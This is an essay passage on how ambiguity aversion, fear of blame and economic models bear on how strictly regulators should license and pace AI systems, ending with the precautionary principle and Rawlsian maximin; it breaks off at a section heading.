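People who choose for others still show the attitudes to unknown odds that they show when choosing for themselves. In *Ambiguity attitudes in decisions for others* (2016), König-Kersting and Trautmann found that people acting for others avoided unknown odds for moderately likely gains and preferred them for unlikely gains. They did so whether or not they were accountable for their choices, so accountability does not always lead people to choose known odds.

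Levati, Napel and Soraperra (2017), in *Collective choices under ambiguity*, tested whether the type of responsibility matters. They gave 447 German students a choice between a known 45% chance of winning €20 and a bet on black or white from an urn with unknown contents. At least one colour had to have a 50% chance or better. Students counted as ambiguity averse if they preferred the 45% chance to a bet on either colour.

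Every student chose once alone and once as a member of an anonymous group of three who would all receive the same payoff. Some groups decided by majority vote. In others, a computer picked one member at random to decide for everyone. In the remaining groups, it picked two members at random. One chose a colour, and the other chose between that colour and the known urn. The table leaves out the few students whose choices were inconsistent.

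| How the group decided | Averse when choosing alone | Averse when choosing in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 63 of 137 (46%) | 63 of 137 (46%) |
| Two delegates | 56 of 139 (40%) | 81 of 139 (58%) |
| One delegate | 68 of 142 (48%) | 77 of 142 (54%) |

With two delegates, thirty students were ambiguity-averse only when they might be delegates and five only when choosing alone, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. With one delegate, the change was smaller, and it was statistically significant in a regression but not in a simple comparison.

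Levati and colleagues had expected fear of blame to make delegates cautious. But a sole delegate has more responsibility than one of two, so if fear of blame explained the effect, it should have been largest with one delegate. They suggest that the effect depends on the group having a member who cannot influence the result. AI regulators usually decide for such people, because most of those affected have no vote on the decisions.

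All these choices involved gains. *Ambiguity attitudes in the loss domain* (2018) reports no systematic difference between choosing for oneself and for others when people faced losses. AI regulators spend much of their time trying to prevent losses, so it would be unsafe to assume that responsibility for others makes them more averse to ambiguity.

### Committees

Levati and colleagues found that majority voting in committees neither corrected members' mistakes nor amplified their caution. They cite a similar result from Brunette, Cabantous and Couture, who in 2015 compared individuals with groups that decided by majority or unanimity. Groups that needed unanimity had up to five attempts to agree. Both kinds of group were less averse to risk than individuals, especially under unanimity, but neither rule clearly changed attitudes to ambiguity.

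Discussion could matter more than voting. In *An examination of ambiguity aversion*, Keller, Sarin and Sounderpandian (2007) asked 70 American MBA students how much they would pay for various hypothetical $100 bets. The students answered alone and then agreed on prices in pairs. On average, individuals would pay $23.94 for a draw from a bag with known contents and $11.21 for a draw from a bag with unknown contents. Pairs would pay $20.27 and $10.79 per person.

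Talking therefore did not make the students ignore the ambiguity. Of the 210 prices the pairs set, 125 were below the average of the two members' earlier answers and 52 were above it. The pairs grew at least as cautious about known odds as about unknown ones, lowering the price of the known bag in 23 cases out of 35 and that of the unknown bag in 18. Everyone also answered alone first, so some of the change could come from answering a second time.

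Charness, Karni and Levin (2013), in *Ambiguity attitudes and social interactions*, studied whether people could persuade one another to change their attitudes to ambiguity. In a version of Ellsberg's three-colour urn, students could win $10 by betting on the colour of a slip drawn from an envelope of 36, and the known number of red slips varied. The researchers classed students as ambiguity averse if they bet on red when fewer than a third of the slips were red and kept doing so as the number rose.

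According to the 2012 working version, *Ambiguity attitudes*, only 8.1% of participants were ambiguity averse, 11.8% were ambiguity seeking, 60.2% were neutral, and the rest chose inconsistently. The students then discussed the bets in pairs, each with at least one neutral member, and chose again. Some received a larger prize if they agreed with their partner. The researchers kept the increase below 13.6% so that nobody would switch just for the money.

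When agreement paid more, neutral students often persuaded partners who were ambiguity seeking or inconsistent. They had no clear influence on ambiguity-averse partners, although there were too few of these for a strong test. If the same happened on a regulatory committee, discussion would make the committee more cautious, because members who liked ambiguity would become neutral while averse members stayed averse.

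Other evidence points to a more general move towards neutrality. Levati and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment by Keck, Diecidue and Budescu in which groups, and individuals who had taken part in a group discussion, made more neutral choices than people who decided alone. Because these results conflict, it is hard to predict how discussion will affect a committee's choices. The finding that voting by itself changes little is firmer, since two experiments with different methods support it.

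### Paying for shared protection

Some dangers require many people to pay for protection that benefits everyone. Cabrales, Brañas and colleagues studied how ambiguity affects such payments in a sample of 1,500 people chosen to represent the Spanish population (*The Effect of Ambiguity in Strategic Environments*, 2022).

Participants imagined belonging to a group of five, each with €5 in a shared safe that a thief might empty. Each privately decided how much to spend on better security. If the group spent enough, it would keep the remaining money nine times out of ten, and otherwise only one time in ten. The amount needed was equally likely to be €5 or €10. In the ambiguous versions, participants were told only that sufficient spending would work "at least" eight times out of ten, or were not told how likely each amount was, or both.

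In theory, ambiguity should make people who follow the maxmin rule contribute more. Suppose four members have each paid €2 and the fifth cares only about the average payoff. With known odds, paying €2 is worth 0.9 × €3 = €2.70 to the fifth member. Paying nothing leaves the group with €8 of security, which is enough half the time. The overall chance of keeping the money is then 50%, so paying nothing is worth 0.5 × €5 = €2.50.

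If both the odds and the amount needed are ambiguous, a maxmin chooser assumes that the group needs €10 and will certainly lose everything if it falls short. Paying €2 is then worth 0.8 × €3 = €2.40. Paying nothing, which was nearly as good as paying when the odds were known, is now worth €0.

The participants did not behave this way. They contributed €2.72 on average, and the averages in the three ambiguous versions were within about 10 cents of the average with known odds. Given the size of the sample, an average effect of more than about 30 cents is unlikely.

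One reason may be that people were already generous. Five average contributions add up to €13.60, more than the group could need, so people had little reason to pay extra. The instructions also didn't draw attention to the ambiguity, and many people may have treated "nine out of ten" and "at least eight out of ten" as much the same. Uncertainty about what the other four would do could have mattered more than either.

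Giving also varied with participants' attitudes to risk and ambiguity. Risk-averse participants gave relatively more when the amount needed was ambiguous. Ambiguity-averse participants gave relatively less when everything was ambiguous, the opposite of what the maxmin theory predicts. However, the researchers calculated both attitudes partly from the same answer, the price at which a person would sell a bet with known odds, so the effects of the two attitudes are hard to separate.

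Cabrales and colleagues conclude that policymakers dealing with problems such as climate change need not worry much about ambiguity. *Risk and ambiguity in a public good game* (Van Driessche, Boun My and Brunette, 2024) provides some support. In its experiment, participants in groups of four divided a budget between reducing the chance of a climate disaster for everyone and limiting their own losses. Hiding the initial chance of disaster did not change the average contribution to the group. When participants could pay to learn that chance, they did so more than half the time.

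But Van Driessche and colleagues also cite experiments in which ambiguity did harm. In one, by Keser and Montmarquette, it reduced voluntary contributions. In another, by Dannenberg and colleagues, groups had to contribute a certain total to avoid a loss, and they cooperated less when that total was ambiguous. The Spanish result is therefore good evidence about one game, but it does not show that ambiguity is generally harmless. These games are also closer to companies or countries sharing the cost of AI safeguards than to an agency deciding on a licence.

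### Blame for harm and blame for delay

Fear of blame can make officials act as if they were averse to ambiguity when they are not. In the licensing example, if an official's best estimate of the chance of catastrophe is 1%, allowing the system is worth 80 and a staged release is worth 55. An ambiguity-neutral official who thinks only about the public will therefore allow the system.

Suppose the official also fears being blamed if a full release leads to catastrophe. If every expert had said 1%, the official could point to their advice, and the blame might be as bad as losing 1,000 units. This lowers the expected value of a full release by 10, to 70, which is still better than 55 for a staged release. If the experts had disagreed, critics would ask why the official ignored the most worried ones, and the blame might be as bad as losing 3,000 units. A full release would then be worth only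 50. The official would stage the release because a full one would be harder to defend, even though the estimated danger is the same.

Blame for blocking a useful technology makes an official more inclined to allow it. Suppose that staging the release brings the official 10 units of blame if no catastrophe happens, because companies and patients complain about the delay. This blame is much milder, but it is 99% likely, so the expected blame is 9.9 units. A staged release is now worth 45.1 to the official, so allowing the system, which is worth 50, is again the better choice.

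The experiments on being judged support the first half of this argument, at least for small bets. They didn't test the second half, because nobody lost anything when a participant chose the known odds. Refusing to act can also seem safer than it is. Ritov and Baron found in 1990 that parents were less willing to vaccinate their children when they lacked information about which children would suffer side effects, although going without a vaccine is also dangerous.

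Officials may often be blamed less for delaying an AI system than for an accident it causes, because the victims of delay are harder to identify. Someone who dies of a disease that the delayed system would have helped to cure will probably never know it. The lost benefits become much more visible if another country releases the same system and patients there recover. That release would also provide evidence about the danger, which would make approval easier to defend.

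Which choice people feel pressure to make also depends on who is judging them. Trautmann and colleagues cite research showing that people who do not know their audience's views tend to choose whatever seems easiest to justify. An official who knows that the government wants rapid growth, or that the public fears AI, has a clearer idea of which decision will attract criticism.

If an agency is cautious because its officials fear blame, hiring people who are comfortable with ambiguity will not remove that caution. A legislature could instead specify in advance how the agency should act when experts disagree, and require any later inquiry to judge officials by the evidence they had at the time.

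## Economic models of how strict regulation should be

A legislature could instruct an agency to be ambiguity averse on the public's behalf, instead of leaving caution to officials who fear blame. It would first want to know whether this would make AI rules stricter, and by how much. Economists have studied how ambiguity aversion affects strictness mainly for climate policy. In their best-known models it favours stricter policy, though the effect ranges from negligible to large, and it can also favour looser policy. In most economic models of AI regulation, the case for caution rests on people's ability to learn about a technology before they commit to it, not on ambiguity aversion.

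### Whether a precaution narrows the disagreement

In the licensing example, a full release is worth 98 if the optimistic expert is right and 0 if the pessimistic one is, a gap of 98. The gap is 24.5 for a staged release and zero for a ban. Greater ambiguity aversion makes a precaution more attractive if the precaution narrows this gap, and less attractive if the precaution widens it.

Millner, Dietz and Heal (2012), in *Scientific Ambiguity and Climate Policy*, proved a version of this for the smooth ambiguity model. In their model, a government chooses how far to cut greenhouse gas emissions, and several scientific models disagree about the benefits. An ambiguity-averse government chooses as if it had changed the weight *w* on each model *m* to

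adjusted weight of m = w_m·φ′(EU_m) / Σ w_n·φ′(EU_n)

where EU_m is the policy's expected utility if model *m* is correct and φ′ is the slope of the function φ. Because φ flattens out as expected utility rises, its slope is steepest for the models with the worst results, and those models gain weight. Suppose the licensing regulator trusts the two experts equally and has an ambiguity aversion of 0.05. While it plans a full release, the pessimist's adjusted weight is over 99%. If it plans a staged release, the pessimist's weight is only 77%, because less depends on which expert is right.

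Ambiguity aversion puts extra weight on the pessimistic models, which leads to a stricter policy if tightening does the most good in those models. Millner and colleagues proved that if this holds at every level of strictness, and tightening has diminishing returns, more ambiguity aversion always means a stricter policy. If tightening does the least good in the pessimistic models, more ambiguity aversion means a looser policy. When neither pattern holds throughout, it can mean either, depending on the details of the models.

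Their simplest illustration uses two models. In one, emissions hardly affect the climate, and in the other they do serious damage. Cutting emissions costs the same in both but helps only in the second, which is also the worse case, so ambiguity aversion favours deeper cuts. Safety tests for AI could work the same way, since they cost money whether or not a system is dangerous but prevent harm only if it is.

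### How large the effect is in climate models

To estimate the size of the effect, Millner and colleagues used DICE, a standard model of the links between the economy and the climate. They gave equal weight to 20 published estimates of how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled. They then compared business as usual with a policy designed to keep carbon dioxide at or below twice its pre-industrial level.

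The result depended on the assumed damage from extreme warming. If five degrees of warming destroyed 25% of economic output, and the government gave future welfare nearly as much weight as present welfare, an ambiguity-neutral government valued the policy as much as a permanent 20% rise in consumption. A strongly ambiguity-averse government valued it as much as a 45% rise. If five degrees destroyed only 6.5% of output, ambiguity aversion made almost no difference. These figures measure how much ambiguity aversion raises the value of one fixed policy, not how much stricter it would make the best policy.

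Berger, Emmerling and Tavoni, in *Managing Catastrophic Climate Risks under Model Uncertainty Aversion*, did let the policy vary. They added a possible catastrophe to DICE, the collapse of the Atlantic currents that carry heat northwards, and assumed that it would permanently destroy 20% of output. For its probability, they used climate scientists' answers to an earlier survey.

| Government's attitude | Extra cut in emissions, 2010–2100 |
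|---|---|
| Neutral towards risk and disagreement between experts | 13.4% |
| Moderately averse to both, so neutral towards ambiguity | 15.3% |
| Moderately averse to risk, strongly averse to disagreement | 18.8% |

The cuts are relative to the best policy in standard DICE, where the currents cannot collapse. Ambiguity aversion adds 3.5 percentage points, the difference between the second and third rows. Including the catastrophe has a much larger effect, so a government makes a bigger mistake by leaving a possible disaster out of its calculations than by including it and ignoring the ambiguity.

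Berger and colleagues also found that ambiguity aversion favoured deeper emissions cuts because the scientists disagreed most about a very hot world. For six degrees of warming, two of them put the chance of collapse at 90%, while three thought there was no chance at any temperature in the survey. Their estimates were much closer together for mild warming, so cutting emissions moved the world towards conditions on which they agreed more closely. When Berger and colleagues replaced the scientists with imaginary experts whose disagreement stayed the same at every temperature, the effect of ambiguity aversion almost vanished.

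Researchers could look for the same pattern in AI by asking experts for the probability of catastrophe under several levels of regulation. If the answers converged as regulation became stricter, an ambiguity-averse regulator would have a reason to tighten the rules. If experts disagreed just as much under strict rules, the regulator would not have that reason.

### When ambiguity aversion favours looser rules

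A precaution can itself have ambiguous effects. KeAi's *Multiple climate ambiguities and optimal carbon emission abatement decisions* (2025), a publisher's summary of research by Peixin Liu and colleagues, reports how three sources of ambiguity changed the best policy in one climate model. Without ambiguity, the best policy cut emissions by 51.5%. Aversion to ambiguity about how strongly the climate responds to emissions raised the best cut to 56.9%, and aversion to ambiguity about economic damage raised it to 54.1%. Aversion to ambiguity about the cost of cutting emissions lowered it to 48.8%.

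The economist Christian Gollier showed in 2011 that an investor who becomes more ambiguity averse does not necessarily buy less of an asset whose returns have unknown odds.

Economists who study prevention distinguish "self-insurance", which limits the size of a loss, from "self-protection", which makes the loss less likely. *The Effect of Ambiguity Aversion on Insurance and Self-protection* (Alary, Gollier and Treich, 2013) found that ambiguity aversion always increases demand for self-insurance but may reduce demand for self-protection.

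An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an AI accident would cause 1,000 units of damage, and two equally credible experts put its probability at 4% and 6%. The expected losses are then 40 and 60. An emergency shutdown system that halved the damage would reduce them to 20 and 30, narrowing the gap between them from 20 to 10. A filter meant to prevent the accident could widen the gap instead. Suppose the first expert thinks the filter would work perfectly, while the second thinks it would lower the probability only from 6% to 5%. The expected losses become 0 and 50, so the gap grows from 20 to 50.

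If the filter costs 15 units, a regulator who averages the two estimates will require it, because the expected loss plus the cost falls from 50 to 40. A maxmin regulator will not require it, because in the worst case that total rises from 60 to 65. The more ambiguity-averse regulator therefore takes less precaution against the accident, although both have the same evidence.

An ambiguity-averse regulator who is uncertain about the benefits of AI still leans towards a ban if the results of a ban are well understood. Ambiguous benefits favour release only if they would be largest in the cases where things would go badly without release.

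Suppose a regulator must decide whether to license an AI system that would make a severe pandemic far less harmful but cause problems of its own. Two equally credible experts disagree about the chance of such a pandemic. Refusing the licence is worth 0 according to the first expert and −100 according to the second, while granting it is worth −55 and −60 respectively. An ambiguity-neutral regulator refuses the licence because −50 is a better average than −57.5, whereas a maxmin regulator grants it because −60 is a better worst case than −100.

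Millner and colleagues argue that such reversals are unlikely for the climate. Even if cutting emissions aggressively cost 10% of the world's output, that loss would be small compared with the damage from more than six degrees of warming, so ambiguity about the climate matters most. This argument does not automatically apply to AI, because a ban could also end very badly, as in the pandemic example.

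### What it is worth to learn before deciding

A regulator might also be able to find out which expert is right before it chooses. In the licensing example, it would allow the system if the chance of catastrophe was 0.1%, for a value of 98, and stage the release if the chance was 5%, for a value of 35. If the regulator gives the two possibilities equal weight, the expected value of choosing with this information is 66.5. Its best choice without the information is worth 49, so the information is worth 17.5.

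| Ambiguity aversion | Best choice now | Choice after learning the chance | Value of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (neutral) | 49 | 66.5 | 17.5 |
| 0.05 | 43.7 | 48.0 | 4.3 |
| No limit (maxmin) | 35 | 35 | 0 |

The maxmin regulator gains nothing because it already plans to stage the release, which guarantees 35. In the worst case, it learns that the chance is 5% and stages the release anyway. Being able to switch to a full release after good news doesn't improve this worst case.

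Learning can be valuable even to a maxmin regulator if bad news would lead it to do something new. Suppose it could also ban the system and pay for the defences against foreign AI described earlier, which are worth 40 if the chance of catastrophe is 5%. The guaranteed value after learning is then 40 instead of 35, so the information is worth 5. But a legislature that wants an agency to invest heavily in research on AI risks should not assume that a more ambiguity-averse agency will be keener to do so.

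Learning matters most when some choices cannot be undone. Suppose that any release will reveal the true chance of catastrophe after a fifth of the system's useful life, and that benefits and expected harm accrue evenly over that life. If the regulator can later withdraw a full release, then releasing the system fully at first and choosing again after learning is worth

0.2 × 49 + 0.8 × 66.5 = 63

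to an ambiguity-neutral regulator. Starting with a staged release is worth 62.7, so there is no reason to hold back. Now suppose that the regulator cannot withdraw a full release, perhaps because the developer will publish the system and anyone can copy it. Full release is then worth only 49, while starting with a staged release is still worth 62.7. Irreversibility makes the cautious start much better, although this regulator has no dislike of ambiguity.

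A risk with a known probability can justify expensive precautions even when there is nothing to learn. In the United States, policymakers value a life at about $10 million. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, notes that avoiding a 1% risk of death is therefore worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's annual output per person. At a 0.1% risk, the same method gives $10,000. The calculation doesn't assume ambiguity aversion, but it requires a probability, and experts' estimates differ by far more than a factor of ten.

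### Slowing adoption across the economy

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, built a model in which both learning and irreversibility favour slow adoption of AI. Every sector of the economy starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, an outcome they call a disaster. If a disaster strikes, some sectors that have already switched cannot switch back, and the damage they do is proportional to how capable the technology has become.

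In the numerical example, the initial probability that a disaster will ever happen is 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. By Bayes's rule, the probability that a disaster is still to come falls to about 8% after 20 years without one and 3% after 40.

A sector should switch when

extra output now > μ × λ × η × (loss if a disaster traps the sector)

where μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the annual rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. At the start, μ × λ × η is 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5, or half a percent a year. That is small, but the loss includes all the damage the trapped sector would go on doing. The sectors with the least potential for damage should therefore switch first, and the others should follow as μ falls and the new technology pulls further ahead.

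In the example, the damage in a trapped sector ranges from one to five times the new technology's output there. If AI raises the growth rate from 2% to 2.6%, the formula implies that 3% of the economy should have adopted AI after 20 years, 29% after 30 years and 78% after 40.

Their most surprising result is that faster progress can justify slower adoption. If growth is 3.8% instead of 2.6%, full adoption should take almost 60 years instead of about 40. A technology that improves faster will also do more damage if it turns out to be harmful, and when most of the benefits lie in the distant future, a few years' delay loses only a small part of them. The result holds only when the potential damage is large, because in sectors where the damage from a disaster would be smaller than the technology's output, faster progress favours faster adoption.

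Private firms adopt too quickly in this model because they ignore some of the damage to everyone else. A tax equal to the expected damage that each firm ignores would correct this if the government could set a different rate for every sector. A single rate would slow adoption in every sector but wouldn't change which sectors adopt first. This may not be enough, because the sectors where AI is most dangerous to society may be the ones where it is most profitable. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of social media platforms that profit from disinformation. They suggest combining the tax with a ban on using the technology in the most dangerous sectors until a set date. They call this ban a "regulatory sandbox", although the term usually means a supervised trial.

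The model contains only ordinary risk. Everyone agrees on the initial 20%, and the imaginary planner who chooses the best policy is neutral towards both risk and ambiguity. If experts could say only that the initial probability was between 5% and 40%, an ambiguity-averse planner who followed the maxmin rule would act as if it were 40%, because a higher probability of disaster makes any plan to adopt the technology worse. With growth of 2.6%, the formula then implies adoption of 3% after 30 years and 22% after 40, a delay of roughly ten years.

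The timetable is only an illustration, and Acemoglu and Lensman warn that their conclusions depend on their assumptions. One assumption that is especially important for AI regulation is that society learns at the same speed however many sectors use the technology. They think this is reasonable because people can often recognise misuse before a technology is widespread. But if some dangers become visible only when people use a system, the regulator learns little by waiting, and a small early release may be better than a long delay.

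### Limited testing before approval

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model one developer over two periods. In the first period, the developer can release an AI system to everyone, to a limited number of test users or to nobody. The more people use it, the more likely first-period use is to reveal how harmful the system is, and with enough users this is certain. In the second period, the developer either releases the system to the whole population or withdraws it.

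The developer is more optimistic than the rest of society about the harm to others, and it bears only a small share of that harm. Without regulation, it tests on too many people and sometimes releases systems that society would reject.

The best policy depends on how uncertain the harm is. If the uncertainty is small, the regulator should approve the system immediately. If it is large, the regulator should require a test and cap the number of users at

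test users = κ × (α × Λ × N/κ)^(1/(1−α))

or at κ if the formula gives a larger number. N is the population, κ is the number of users needed for a conclusive test, and α measures how quickly a bigger test becomes more informative. Λ is the expected benefit of learning, per member of the population, divided by the expected net harm of exposing one more person during the test. For example, suppose a country has a million people, a conclusive test needs 10,000 users, α is 0.5 and Λ is 0.01. The regulator should allow 2,500 test users, which gives a 50% chance of learning about the harm. If Λ were twice as high, it should allow all 10,000.

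Taxes do not work as well as a limit on users, because developers and society disagree about how much damage to expect. Suppose society expects a system to do 50 units of damage, its developer expects only 10, and a release would earn the developer 30. If the developer must pay for any damage, it expects a profit of 20 and releases the system, although society expects a net loss of 20. A tax charged in advance can correct for the developer's optimism only if the regulator knows how optimistic the developer is, and developers would then pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. A limit on users avoids this problem because the regulator does not need to know what the developer believes.

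In this model, the developer and the public have different beliefs, but no one is ambiguity averse. The regulator shares the public's single, definite set of beliefs and maximises expected welfare. The two-stage policy is therefore best according to society's beliefs. If the developer is right and the public is too fearful, the policy delays or blocks useful systems. Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that everyone outside the company has the same beliefs, which is a difficulty when citizens disagree with one another, as discussed earlier.

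The model also assumes that the regulator can fully reverse the first release, and that expected harm grows with the number of users, so a small test poses only a small danger. These assumptions are reasonable for a chatbot that might give bad financial advice, but much less so for a system that could help a single test user make a biological weapon. For such a system, the regulator would have to reduce the danger of the test itself, for instance by choosing the testers carefully.

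### A sandbox with a moving limit

In the two-stage model, everyone sees the test results, but real developers usually know more about their systems than regulators do. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024, revised November 2025) examines what a regulator should do if it does not know what the firm is learning or how much risk the firm is willing to take.

In their model, a technology is either beneficial or harmful, and the regulator and the firm start with the same probability that it is harmful. The firm develops or deploys it gradually, and neither side can reverse any step. Both learn along the way, but the firm learns at least as much as the regulator and is more willing to take risks. The regulator judges each possible rule by its lowest expected payoff across everything the firm might learn and every preference the firm might have.

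An "adaptive sandbox" has been proved to give the best possible guarantee. The firm may proceed as far as it likes up to a limit, without extra taxes. The regulator sets the limit where it would stop if it controlled the technology directly and had only its own information. It loosens the limit when its evidence is reassuring and tightens it when the evidence is worrying.

The proof has two main steps. First, no rule can guarantee more than direct control would achieve, because the firm might know no more than the regulator. Second, the sandbox always does at least as well as direct control. If the firm stops before the limit, it must have learned something discouraging. The regulator is more cautious, so it would also have wanted to stop had it known the same thing. If the firm reaches the limit, the result is the same as under direct control.

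The limit has to be firm because of what Koh and Sanguanmoo call "weak optimism". Suppose a system has a million users. The regulator would let it expand only if the chance of serious harm were below 2%, while the firm would expand at anything below 4%. Months without an accident have lowered the firm's private estimate from 5% to 3%, so the firm wants to expand, but the regulator would stop it if it had the same data. If the estimate had fallen to 1%, both would want to expand, but the regulator cannot tell the two cases apart. Without a robust rule, weak optimism can make the outcome for society arbitrarily bad, even if the firm is only slightly more willing to take risks than the regulator.

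The sandbox has two other advantages. First, it never does worse than other rules that offer the same worst-case guarantee and don't alternate between penalising and rewarding further development, and it sometimes does better than each of them. Second, the regulator has no reason to change the rule later. If a firm stops early, the regulator infers that it too would have wanted the firm to stop, so the firm cannot get a looser limit by pretending to hesitate.

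Of the AI models described here, this one comes closest to including ambiguity aversion, since the regulator follows a maxmin rule. But the ambiguity is only about the firm. Both sides start with an agreed probability that the technology is harmful, and the regulator needs that probability to set the limit. If one expert says 0.1% and another says 5%, the theorem does not determine which figure to use. A regulator would first have to settle that disagreement with one of the decision rules described earlier.

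A regulator that sees only a developer's growing confidence should not relax its limits until it has evidence that it can assess for itself. A developer that wants a higher limit therefore has a reason to share its data.

### Licences that only compliant providers want

Regulators can also deal with hidden knowledge by making licences unprofitable for providers that know their systems are unsafe. Suppose a licence costs 10 units and lets a provider earn 12 if its system passes a randomly chosen safety check, and nothing otherwise. A provider whose system passes 90% of such checks expects to earn 10.8 and will buy a licence. A provider whose system passes 80% expects to earn 9.6 and will not buy one, even though the regulator has never examined its system.

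*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) shows when a set of licences can attract every compliant provider and deter all the others. This is possible only if the non-compliant results form a "credal set", a closed and convex set of probability distributions. Convexity here means that a random mixture of two non-compliant systems must also be non-compliant.

Ordinary rules can easily fail this condition. Suppose a regulator requires an error rate of at most 10% in both English and French. One model makes errors 2% of the time in English and 14% in French, and another does the reverse, so both fail. A provider that sends each request to one of the two models at random has an error rate of 8% in each language and passes without improving either model.

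Licences cannot fix this, because the mixture produces the same test results as an honest provider's single model with an 8% error rate in both languages. Under any given licence, the honest provider's expected earnings are the average of what the two failing models would earn. If the honest provider expects to earn more than the fee, at least one of the failing models would too, so the regulator cannot admit the honest provider without also admitting one it wants to exclude.

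Checklists are especially vulnerable, because a system that fails any item is non-compliant. A regulator can close the loophole by treating every such mixture as non-compliant, but this also shuts out honest providers with the same results. How much the loophole matters depends on the harm. A mixture with an 8% error rate may serve users reasonably well, but a service that sends half its requests to a model with a dangerous capability is still dangerous.

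Singh and colleagues use a set of probability distributions, as maxmin expected utility does, but their set describes which test results break the rules, not doubts about how dangerous AI is. They assume that providers know how their systems perform on average and maximise expected profit, so the model contains ordinary risk and hidden information, but no ambiguity aversion.

### When firms race

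The models so far consider each company's choices separately, but in a race, a company that slows down may only let a rival finish first. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. Each company divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely if it wins.

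When the same total resources are spread over more firms, each devotes a larger share to speed, and the danger rises. If there are enough firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Suppose ten equally matched firms are racing. Success would earn the winner 100 units, but there is a 30% chance that AGI will cause a catastrophe in which every firm loses 500. Reaching AGI is therefore worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 500 = −80 to the winner. But a firm that drops out still faces the expected loss of 150 if the others continue. If it stays, it also has a one-in-ten chance of winning, which is worth 0.1 × 0.7 × 100 = 7 units, so it stays.

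The number of firms also affects whether limiting their resources, such as computing power, makes AGI safer. In every case, firms with more resources reach AGI sooner. But when there are few firms, they may use extra resources to improve safety as well as speed, according to a summary of the research (UChicago Harris, 2026). A limit on computing power could then increase the danger. According to the summary, a publicly funded project that puts safety first could also help, because private competitors might respond by becoming more cautious.

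Standard investment theory predicts that companies will delay when a project's prospects are very uncertain, since they can learn more before committing. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan asks why the United States and China are accelerating investment in AI despite acknowledging that it could cause a global catastrophe, and models their behaviour as a contest to move first. The firms in this model face ordinary risk and compare expected payoffs, but the model still affects the case for waiting, because a firm that waits may learn more but lose the race.

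A regulator whose rules cover only some competitors therefore cannot count on the full value of learning calculated earlier. If it delays one company's system while a rival releases a similar one, the public still faces much of the danger. A rule that binds all competitors would let each slow down without falling behind. Bueno de Mesquita suggests that this may be why some AI companies ask for regulation while investing billions in the race.

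## Maximin and the case for precautionary AI rules

Most of the economic models in the previous section assume an agreed probability that AI will be harmful. Supporters of the precautionary principle argue that governments can justify protective rules without one. Their most developed argument relies on maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It makes a good case for AI safeguards that could prevent a catastrophe at little cost. Its case for a ban is much weaker, because a ban could sacrifice large benefits and might not prevent the catastrophe.

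### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle emerged in West Germany in the 1970s, as the government responded to acid rain and pollution of the North Sea. It now has more than twenty definitions. The economist Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, picks out three levels of strictness:

| Form | Example | When it applies | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
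| Weak | Rio Declaration, 1992 | Threats of serious or irreversible damage | Governments may not use scientific uncertainty as an excuse to put off cost-effective protection |
| Strong | Wingspread Statement, 1998 | Any threat of harm to health or the environment | Governments should take precautions, and whoever proposes the activity bears the burden of proof |
| Super-strong | Friends of the Earth testimony to the US Senate, 2002 | An uncertain risk of significant damage | Governments stop the activity until science shows that the damage will not happen |

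Read literally, the super-strong form requires certainty, a higher standard than a criminal conviction needs. No AI developer could meet it, because no number of successful tests can prove that a system will never cause a disaster.

People who worry about AI appeal to both ends of this scale. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the Rio wording and argues that alarm among leading AI experts is enough to establish a threat of serious or irreversible damage, and that conclusive proof could come too late. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, the British peer Lord Hunt supports a campaign to prohibit AI that far surpasses humans until scientists agree that it can be built safely. The public may be even stricter. Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations* reports a late-2025 poll of 1,928 British adults, 89% of whom agreed that companies should not release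 AI products until they are proved safe. The pollsters warned respondents that this might slow things down but mentioned nothing else that people might lose.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers the weak form of the precautionary principle trivial, since hardly anyone insists on absolute proof before acting. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives a reply by the philosopher Daniel Steel, who argues that the weak form still limits how governments may decide. If an agency does nothing because its method requires numerical probabilities and it has none, it is treating uncertainty as a reason for inaction. Regulators did this with asbestos when they disregarded early warnings because nobody had yet proved that it caused lung disease.

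The weak form is therefore a good answer to an official who refuses to act on AI until forecasters agree, but it does not help the official choose between a safety test and a ban.

### Rawls's conditions and Gardiner's principle

The philosopher John Rawls used maximin in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagined people choosing the basic principles of their society without knowing whether they would be rich or poor in it. Rawls accepted that maximin is usually a bad rule, but thought it reasonable when three conditions hold together:

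- The chooser has no reliable probabilities.
- The chooser cares very little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The rejected options could have outcomes that the chooser can hardly accept.

An example in the encyclopedia shows why maximin needs such conditions. One option is worth 7 or 6, depending on events, and another is worth 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, which gives up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

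In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned Rawls's conditions into a precautionary principle for public policy. In his example, one option will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and the other will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. You might well take the first option if the chance of being shot were one in ten million, but risking your life for an extra $50 looks foolish if you have no idea what the chance is.

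Gardiner added that the threat must be realistic. Otherwise, anyone could block a new technology by inventing a disaster. Hopster, writing about climate decisions, observes that scholars who disagree about almost everything else in this debate accept this requirement.

Gardiner thought that climate change and genetically modified crops both met the conditions. Sunstein remarks that the crops now look like a poor example, which is a reason to be cautious about applying the argument to any new technology. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) casts doubt on whether a single rule can capture people's intuitions about precaution, and argues that a collection of practices from navigation captures them better.

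### How well AI fits the conditions

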